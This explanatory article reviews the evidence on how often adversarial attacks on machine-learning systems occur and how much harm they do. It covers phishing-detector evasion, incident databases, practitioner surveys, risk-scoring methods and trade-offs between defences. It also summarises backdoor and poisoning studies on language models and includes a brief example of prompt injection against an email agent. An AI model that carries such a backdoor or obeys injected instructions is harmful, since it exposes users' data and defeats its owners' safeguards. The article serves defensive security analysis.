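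At a seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The discussion led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), for which Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

The researchers then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which imitate a bank or another trusted service to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority of these pages differed from anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades. *Real Attackers Don't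 Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 such pages.

The researchers attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes, which may not have been deliberate attacks on the detector. For example, the model may misclassify a criminal's new fake login page simply because that design wasn't in its training data.

The sample would also miss the most successful adversarial pages, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would never have reached the experts, so the absence of such pages from the sample is weak evidence that nobody makes them.

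The second case study was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past detectors they could only query. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimisation. Among the leading teams, the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the attack with the fewest queries was not the fastest. A criminal whose pages may stay online for only a short time might accept 288 extra queries in order to finish early.

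The third case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers combine machine learning with other methods and block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach, so fooling the neural network alone would not get the spam through. The result also takes time to appear, so a spammer may not know which message triggered a block or whether a model was involved.

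Researchers have published little on such systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from the four main security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 covered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the attacker's working time. According to a comment quoted on Apruzzese and colleagues' poster, the main expense is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks without an obvious signature, not the optimisation. AI coding agents can now do much of that engineering, so cost may deter fewer attackers than it did in 2022.

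A larger study of phishing supports part of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* examined 451,000 real phishing websites and found that attackers avoided detection in three main ways: using relatively simple strategies, imitating harmless logos, and attacking the detection system directly. The direct attacks mean that some criminals do seem to respond to the machine learning, although such attacks need not involve gradients.

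The title of the study by Apruzzese and colleagues is stronger than its conclusion. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)." There has been little progress on the question since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, repeats the finding without adding new cases. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that simple tricks often work well enough that attackers have little need for anything more elaborate.

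### What incident databases record

Piao and colleagues compared the 260 conference papers with recorded incidents of harm. They took 1,130 incidents, up to December 2024, from the AI Incident Database and kept only the 320 that involved any of 47 AI companies.

About 26 per cent of the incidents involved discrimination or toxic content, 25 per cent failures and limitations of AI systems, 15 per cent misinformation, and 11 per cent compromised privacy. The categories that include adversarial examples and model theft made up less than 10 per cent, although these attacks dominate the research.

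These figures can't show that attacks are rare compared with research on them, because most of the database isn't about attacks. It can include a chatbot inventing a court case even when no attacker was involved, but a security conference wouldn't normally publish a paper on that subject. A fairer comparison would count only deliberate attacks on models, but the database often doesn't record intent.

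Adversa's list of incidents has the same problem. Only two of its six main examples involve an attack on a model. Tay was poisoned, and protesters in Hong Kong used masks and make-up to avoid face recognition, which is evasion. The other examples include crashes of Tesla cars on Autopilot, an LG robot that stopped responding on stage and the retailer Target's use of purchase records to predict pregnancies.

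### Three grades of evidence

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS uses three grades of evidence. An attack is feasible if researchers have made it work in an academic setting, demonstrated if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and realized if a real attacker has used it. The table applies these definitions to the cases described so far. The grades in the table are not MITRE's, which cover a different list of techniques.

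| Attack | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with simple changes | Realized | Image spam; phishing pages |
| Evasion with gradients | Demonstrated | Researchers' attack on Gmail's file-type detector |
| Poisoning | Realized | Tay; the emails sent to corrupt Gmail's spam filter |
| Backdoors | Demonstrated | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service |
| Membership inference | Demonstrated | Models that researchers trained on Google's and Amazon's cloud services |
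| Training-data extraction | Demonstrated | Books recovered from commercial chatbots |
| Model extraction | Realized | Copying campaigns that Anthropic and Google reported |
| Reprogramming | Demonstrated | Clarifai's content-moderation service |

Some of these grades are borderline. The test of membership inference was less realistic than an attack on another organisation's model, and the evidence for model extraction comes from the targets themselves. The use of company chatbots for unrelated work doesn't raise the grade for learned reprogramming, because people do this with ordinary requests.

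Of all the attack families, backdoors have the largest gap between the attention they get and the evidence of criminal use. None of the cases above involves a criminal who planted a trigger in a model's weights and later used it. Criminals may have easier options, or any backdoors they planted may have stayed hidden.

A grade also doesn't measure how often an attack occurs, because one confirmed attack is enough for the top grade. Evasion with simple changes and poisoning both count as realized, but spammers alter messages every day, whereas the known poisoning cases are few enough to list by name.

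### What practitioners worry about

Two surveys asked practitioners to compare the attacks. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity, and asked which attack would affect their organisation most. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners how relevant each of several attacks was to their work. This survey preceded the one about access, which had 271 participants.

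| Attack | Organisations that chose it, Kumar and colleagues | Average relevance, Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 2.37 |
| Model extraction | 6 | 1.71 |
| Model inversion | 4 | not asked |
| Backdoors | 4 | 1.76 |
| Membership inference | 3 | 1.71 |
| Evasion | 2 | 1.99 |
| Reprogramming | 0 | not asked |

Poisoning came first in both surveys, but neither measured how often attacks occur. Kumar and colleagues asked about the effect of an attack, so an organisation could choose poisoning because it would be disastrous, even if nobody had tried it. Grosse and colleagues offered four answers from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", and a participant's choice could reflect the attack's likelihood, its harm or the kind of system the participant worked on.

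The first survey also reports 29 choices, more than the number of organisations, although each could choose only one attack. As in Adversa's ranking, combining the privacy attacks changes the order. Model extraction, model inversion and membership inference together received 13 choices, compared with 10 for poisoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked higher partly because Tay was well known, and one financial company cited Tay as its reason for concern. They also suggest that altered physical objects ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones.

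In the second survey, everyone saw the attacks in the same order, with poisoning first. Grosse and colleagues suspect that participants got tired, which could have lowered the later ratings. The averages also include people who gave no rating, so the exact values are hard to interpret. An invented attack, in which training data deletes a model that doesn't exist yet, averaged only 0.26, which suggests that most participants were reading the descriptions. Apart from poisoning's lead, the differences between the real attacks were small enough to be due to chance.

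The second survey is more useful for learning what participants had seen. About 17 per cent said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of the 139 participants, when describing the most serious case, reported something that the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning. Three described evasion and two poisoning. Other answers were too vague to classify or concerned ordinary security problems, such as stolen computing time.

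Even these five are uncertain. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In a clearer case of poisoning, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation, and some delayed the work or sabotaged the labels. Such an attacker needs no optimisation and already has the access that outsiders usually lack.

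One survey participant, asked about membership inference, described users who tried different comments to find out which ones triggered the abuse and spam filters, then shared the results. This is manual black-box evasion, but the participant apparently didn't count it as evasion. Survey answers can therefore miscount attacks even when people have noticed what happened.

Evasion can rank among the top threats when practitioners assess a particular system. FRAME's developers tested their method on six working systems, including one that ranks product reviews for an online shop. Evasion through queries was among the highest-ranked threats for nearly every system, and the people who ran the systems agreed. But they only had to accept or reject a list FRAME had produced, which makes agreement easier than if they had ranked the attacks themselves.

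### Why the true frequency is unknown

The number of papers on an attack partly reflects fashion, because a striking result leads other researchers to publish variants and comparisons. Adversa's yearly counts of papers grew 18-fold between 2016 and 2019, but this can't mean that attackers became 18 times as active. Similarly, the levelling-off of research on tabular data doesn't mean that banks are safer.

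Incident lists have a different weakness, because an attack enters them only if someone notices it and then reports it. As a rough formula:

recorded incidents = attacks × share noticed × share reported

Suppose 10,000 evasion attacks take place, and victims notice 10 per cent of them and report one in a thousand of those. The database records one evasion incident. If only four poisoning attacks take place, but victims notice half of them and report half of those, the database also records one poisoning incident. The two attacks look equally common, although evasion is 2,500 times as frequent.

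The share of attacks that are noticed differs greatly between families. A user who finds spam in an inbox can see that the filter failed. Someone who tests whether a medical record was in a training set may send a few ordinary-looking queries, and the patient has no way of knowing. Users are also unlikely to notice a dormant backdoor or a reprogrammed model. A provider has a better chance of spotting the many queries needed to copy a large model, which may be one reason companies have reported model extraction but not membership inference.

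Reporting is selective too. Piao and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database relies on media reports and public submissions, which favour newsworthy events, and that companies may fix technical weaknesses without publicising them. They also looked at 264 AI companies for disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how to report security problems. They found no reporting channel at 36 per cent, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks were among the problems that policies most often excluded.

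An organization's incentive to disclose an attack also depends on the type of attack. An AI developer that announces the theft of its model presents itself as a competitor's victim, whereas a hospital that announces a leak from its diagnostic model admits that it failed its patients. Very common attacks may go unreported because each incident is too minor to report, as with a single spam message.

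How often an attack occurs depends on what is counted. A spammer who sends one altered message to a million people has carried out one evasion attack if we count campaigns, or a million if we count messages. The attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's filter were poisoning a single system. Counting messages would make evasion far more common than the other families of attack, while counting campaigns would narrow the gap.

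Owners of deployed systems could produce better figures than papers or public databases provide. A phishing detector's owner could have experts check a random sample of all pages, including those the model confidently passed, which would reveal successful attacks that the sample of uncertain pages missed. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods for determining whether someone used gradients to make an input. Evidence of privacy attacks would have to come from query logs, where a curious user and a careful attacker can look the same.

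## How much damage each attack does

The results of evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks have no common unit. An evasion attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time causes nine errors a day if the attacker makes ten attempts a day. A poisoning attack that lowers accuracy by two percentage points causes 20,000 more errors a day in a model that handles a million inputs a day, because the drop applies to everyone's inputs, not just the attacker's. A privacy attack might reveal only one medical record, but that leak may matter more to the patient than any of those errors matter to anyone else.

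Success rates can also mislead within one family of attacks. For example, the average accuracy of membership inference is misleading. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) therefore estimate how likely each record is to have been in the training data, which lets an attacker focus on the most exposed records.

### Five questions about the harm

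The table compares typical cases from each family of attacks by how many inputs or people the attack affects, how long the harm lasts, how visible it is, whether anyone can reverse it, and who bears the loss.

| Attack | How many | How long | How visible | How reversible | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | One decision per altered input | Usually one decision | Often obvious once someone sees the output | The owner can correct the decision, but not always its consequences | Users and third parties |
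| Poisoning | Everyone whose inputs fall in the affected region | Until the owner retrains on clean data | Tests reveal a large loss of accuracy but may miss a narrow one | Retraining repairs the model but not past decisions | Users, and the owner who pays for retraining |
| Backdoor | Inputs with the trigger, in every copy of the model | Until someone finds and removes it | Almost invisible before use | Uncertain, since it may survive later training | Users, including those of other companies that reuse the model |
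| Leak of training data | The people in the exposed records | Permanently | Victims seldom find out | Irreversible | The people in the data |
| Model extraction | One owner | As long as the copy is useful | Query logs may reveal it | Irreversible | The owner |
| Reprogramming | The attacker's own queries | While access lasts | Bills and query logs may reveal it | The owner can block the attacker but not recover the computing time | The owner, and any victims of the new task |

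Visible harm tends to be short-lived because someone notices it and steps in. When researchers tested the risk-assessment method *FRAME* on an online shop's review-ranking system, the system's owners considered attacks that slow it down less serious than attacks that distort the rankings, because users or administrators would quickly notice a slowdown. A backdoor can do more damage than you would expect from how often it is used, because nobody knows to look for it.

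Totals can also hide how the damage is distributed. If a poisoned model's extra errors all fall on one small group, each member of that group is much worse off than if the same number of errors were spread across all users.

### From the model to the system around it

A wrong output does no harm until a person or another program acts on it. For attacks that cause wrong outputs, a rough estimate of the damage is

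damage = attempts × success rate × share that passes other checks × cost per item

Suppose an attacker fools a model in 90 of 100 attempts, but a second check stops 95 per cent of the resulting errors, so an average of 4.5 get through. Another model is more robust and is fooled only 45 times in 100 attempts, but it has no second check behind it. All 45 errors get through, and that system suffers ten times the damage.

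This calculation assumes that the second check catches the attacker's inputs as often as it catches other errors. An attacker who knows about the second check can look for inputs that pass both checks. In the test on Gmail, for example, the researchers altered their file to fool the older file-type tools as well as the neural network.

The system around the model can also increase the damage. A prompt injection may produce a misleading answer for one user if the chatbot can only write text, but if the same model runs as an agent that can read an inbox and send messages, one injected instruction could expose every email in the inbox. The model makes a similar error in both cases, but the agent's permissions allow more damage. Restricting those permissions can therefore reduce the damage even if the attack succeeds just as often.

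### An invented example: a million images a day

All the figures in this example are invented. A photo-sharing site uses a filter to block banned images, and the filter handles a million images a day. It suffers four attacks:

- An evasion attacker uploads 1,000 crafted images, and 900 of them pass, once each.
- A poisoner lowers the filter's accuracy by one percentage point for 30 days, which causes 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 300,000 errors.
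- An attacker with a backdoor uses the trigger 100 times, and it works every time.
- A privacy attacker extracts 1,000 users' records on one occasion.

The table gives the total loss under three assumptions about costs. In the first, every item costs $1. In the second, an ordinary error costs one cent, a crafted or triggered image that passes costs $10, and a leaked record costs $100. The third is the same as the second, except that each triggered image costs $2,000.

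| Attack | Items | Equal costs | Different costs | Different costs, with expensive triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 300,000 | $300,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Leak | 1,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Crafted images | 900 | $900 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Backdoor | 100 | $100 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

Poisoning does the most damage under equal costs. The leak does the most under the second set of costs, and the backdoor does the most under the third. A cost of $2,000 might be reasonable if the attacker saves the trigger for images that advertise a fraud. The leak does more damage than the poisoning if a leaked record costs over 300 times as much as an ordinary error. The threshold is about 333 times for the crafted images and 3,000 times for the backdoor.

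The loss from poisoning also depends on the kind of error, which an accuracy figure alone doesn't show. One cent may be a fair estimate of the loss when the filter blocks a holiday photo until its owner complains. But suppose one upload in a hundred is a banned image, and the filter used to catch them all. If the poisoned filter lets every banned image through, its accuracy also falls by exactly one point. At $10 per image, the loss over 30 days is $3 million, more than any other figure in the example.

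Other parts of the system change the ranking again. If moderators remove nine in ten of the banned images before anyone sees them, the loss from the crafted images falls from $9,000 to $900 and the highest figure for the backdoor falls from $200,000 to $20,000, but the loss from the leak stays the same. If the owner notices the poisoning after three days instead of 30, the loss from the poisoning falls by 90 per cent.

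Model extraction and reprogramming don't fit this calculation, because they can do harm without causing errors in the filter. The owner would have to estimate lost sales or the extra computing bill instead. To decide which defence to buy, the owner would also need to know how likely each attack is, and incident counts are a poor guide to that.

### A risk score for each attack

*FRAME* is a method for scoring the risk of each attack on a particular system from 0 to 10. The system's owner chooses one possible attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire with that attacker in mind. The first part covers the model's task, data and design. The owner then rates how easily the attacker could meet certain conditions, such as altering the training data, in the second part, and the severity of 11 possible consequences, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, in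 the third. The software converts these ratings to numbers between 0 and 1.

To estimate how feasible an attack is, the software multiplies the ratings for all the conditions the attack needs and rescales the result. It takes the success rate from published attacks on similar systems, using a weighted average of looser matches if there is no exact one. Feasibility times success rate gives a likelihood L, which the software calculates separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as stickers on a sign. It then combines them:

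L = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)

score = 10 × L × impact, up to a maximum of 10

If the two likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.2, L is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and an impact of 0.7 gives a score of 4.2. The impact is meant to rise with the number and severity of the consequences, but the printed formula multiplies (1 − severity) over all of them, which would make the impact fall. Subtracting that product from 1 would fit the description.

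The attacker chosen for the review-ranking system posts reviews while posing as a buyer. Two forms of evasion scored highest, at 5.984 and 5.593. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.849 and 2.737, and model extraction scored 2.682. The order differed for other systems. Attacks on availability ranked high for a satellite communication system that has to respond in real time, and privacy risks ranked high for an email malware detector because its data is sensitive and protected by regulations.

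Three specialists gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across six systems, but they had seen the rankings before they rated them, and nobody compared the scores with actual losses. The scores are also given to three decimal places, which is more precision than a five-step scale can support. The specialists recommended adding a question about the number of queries, because an attack that needs many queries is easier to detect.

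The owner still has to judge how severe each consequence would be, which is the hardest part. The questionnaire has no separate questions about how many people would suffer, for how long, or whether anyone could undo the harm. The owner also decides how much weight to give losses to outsiders.

### A map from attacks to consequences

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, links 11 types of attack to 11 impacts, which it groups under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Readers can look up the possible impacts of an attack or the attacks that could cause an impact. For example, the guide lists energy-latency attacks and tampering with the model as possible causes of "computational waste".

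Prompt injection can cause six of the 11 impacts, more than any other attack. It can leak the application's instructions, users' inputs or internal data, corrupt internal data, get around safeguards, and compromise the whole system. Evasion can cause only two, a wrong output and a misleading explanation of an output. The number of impacts doesn't measure severity, since a single wrong output can be fatal in a car, while leaked instructions may be harmless.

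The guide also covers chains of attacks, such as model extraction that leads to evasion. Kiribuchi and colleagues single out system compromise because it can lead to many further attacks, including ordinary hacking, and can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. An assessment that covers only the model's outputs would miss this damage.

The guide contains no scores for severity or likelihood, so the assessor has to supply both. It also leaves out federated learning and has no entry for reprogramming. It is most useful as a checklist of consequences that an assessor might otherwise overlook. *FRAME* goes further and produces a ranking, which is only as reliable as the owner's ratings and the published success rates.

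### When one defence makes another attack worse

An assessor also has to consider how a defence affects the other risks. *FRAME* recalculates the scores for the review-ranking system with adversarial training added. It multiplies the two evasion scores by 0.3, a success rate taken from studies of models with this defence, which lowers them to 1.795 and 1.678. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because the original scores already included a success rate. If the defence cut that rate from 60 to 30 per cent, for example, the score should only halve.

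They left the scores for privacy attacks unchanged because adversarial training isn't designed to prevent those attacks, but it can make them worse. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference against networks with and without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 57.43 per cent of the time against an ordinary network and 75.67 per cent against one with adversarial training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

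They also report the attacker's advantage over guessing, which is twice the difference between the attack's accuracy and 50 per cent. It is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for an attack that is always right. The table compares ordinary training with the leakiest of three kinds of adversarial training:

| Dataset | Advantage, ordinary training (%) | Highest advantage, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
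| Yale Face | 11.70 | 37.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 14.24 | 28.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.86 | 51.34 |

Song and colleagues also tested three defences with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. With these included, the largest increase was 4.5-fold, on Yale Face.

Adversarial training leaks more about which images were in the training set because it makes the model's predictions stable around those images, and much of that stability doesn't carry over to new ones. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 96 per cent of its training images after an attacker altered them, but only 47 per cent of altered new images. An attacker can therefore alter an image slightly and check whether the model remains confident in the correct answer. If it does, the image was probably in the training set.

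The results measure average accuracy, so they don't show how many members an attacker could identify with few false accusations. The researchers also chose the threshold that maximized accuracy, while a real attacker would have to estimate it, but the increase is still large enough to matter.

Suppose adversarial training halves the number of crafted images that pass the invented photo filter. At $10 per image, this would save $4,500. An extra 45 leaked records at $100 each would cancel that saving. Lower accuracy on ordinary images could cancel it too. The CIFAR-10 network lost 7.76 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, and the same drop in the filter would cause 77,600 more errors a day. At one cent each, those errors would cancel the saving in under six days.

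Better protection against model inversion can also come with weaker protection against evasion. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied defences against model inversion of face-recognition models. For one group of defences, each percentage-point drop in the share of recognisable reconstructions came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 percentage points in accuracy under evasion, depending on how much the attacker could change the input.

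Their explanation is that a classifier can rely on stable patterns that mean something to people, such as the shape of a nose, or on faint patterns that a small change to the image destroys. A model that relies on faint patterns is easy to fool, but an attacker has little from which to reconstruct a recognisable face. To test this, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training, so that a network learned to rely on the faint patterns. The share of recognisable reconstructions fell from 84 to 6.5 per cent, and the network became more vulnerable to evasion.

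*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the trade-off between privacy and robustness applies to recent defences that block the gradients an attacker follows, once the attacker adapts to them. Defences of this kind had been expected to avoid the trade-off.

### What researchers know about other combinations

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) reviewed the evidence more broadly in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*. They set seven defences against eight risks, including unfair treatment of particular groups. Of the 56 combinations, 14 had no research at all. Several of the others showed a defence making another risk worse:

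- Removing unusual training examples can keep out poison, but the retrained model then memorises other records, which become easier targets for membership inference.
- Differentially private training limits leaks but can leave examples closer to the boundary between classes, where a smaller change is enough for evasion. One study found that suitable settings can avoid this.
- Explaining a model's decisions helps people detect bias, but it also tells an attacker more about where the boundary lies, which helps with both evasion and model extraction.
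- Many watermarks, which help an owner prove that someone has copied a model, consist of planted examples that the model memorises. They only work on a model that is open to this kind of poisoning.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that overfitting and memorisation explain most of these effects, but this can't be the whole explanation. When Torp and colleagues trained a network on faces with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, model inversion failed to reconstruct the faces.

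Some side effects are helpful, but only up to a point. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, planted a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters by poisoning some of its 67,349 fine-tuning examples. They then repeated the training with differential privacy at ε = 1, a fairly strict setting:

| Poisoned examples | Backdoor success, ordinary training (%) | Backdoor success, private training (%) |
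|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 98.6 |

Private training looked like an excellent defence against backdoors with 67 poisoned examples but useless with 3,367, so testing only one of these amounts would have been misleading. It limits the influence of each example, which can suppress a small group of poisoned examples but not thousands that all shift the model in the same direction. It also lowered accuracy on clean text by up to 7.6 points.

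Waheed and colleagues also examined two of the combinations the review listed as unexplored. Removing unusual examples did not noticeably affect how closely a stolen copy matched the original model. Adversarial training affected attribute inference inconsistently across datasets. In a further test, adversarial training often made the stolen copy match the original more closely, but on harder datasets the original had become less accurate, so the attacker got a worse model.

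Real systems may need more than two defences at once. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 defences, got 11 of them working in a common test system and tried 700 combinations. How one defence affected another depended on the stage at which the developer applied each and, within a stage, on their order. Testing each defence separately therefore can't establish how well the finished system is protected, so the developer has to test the whole combination in the order it will run.
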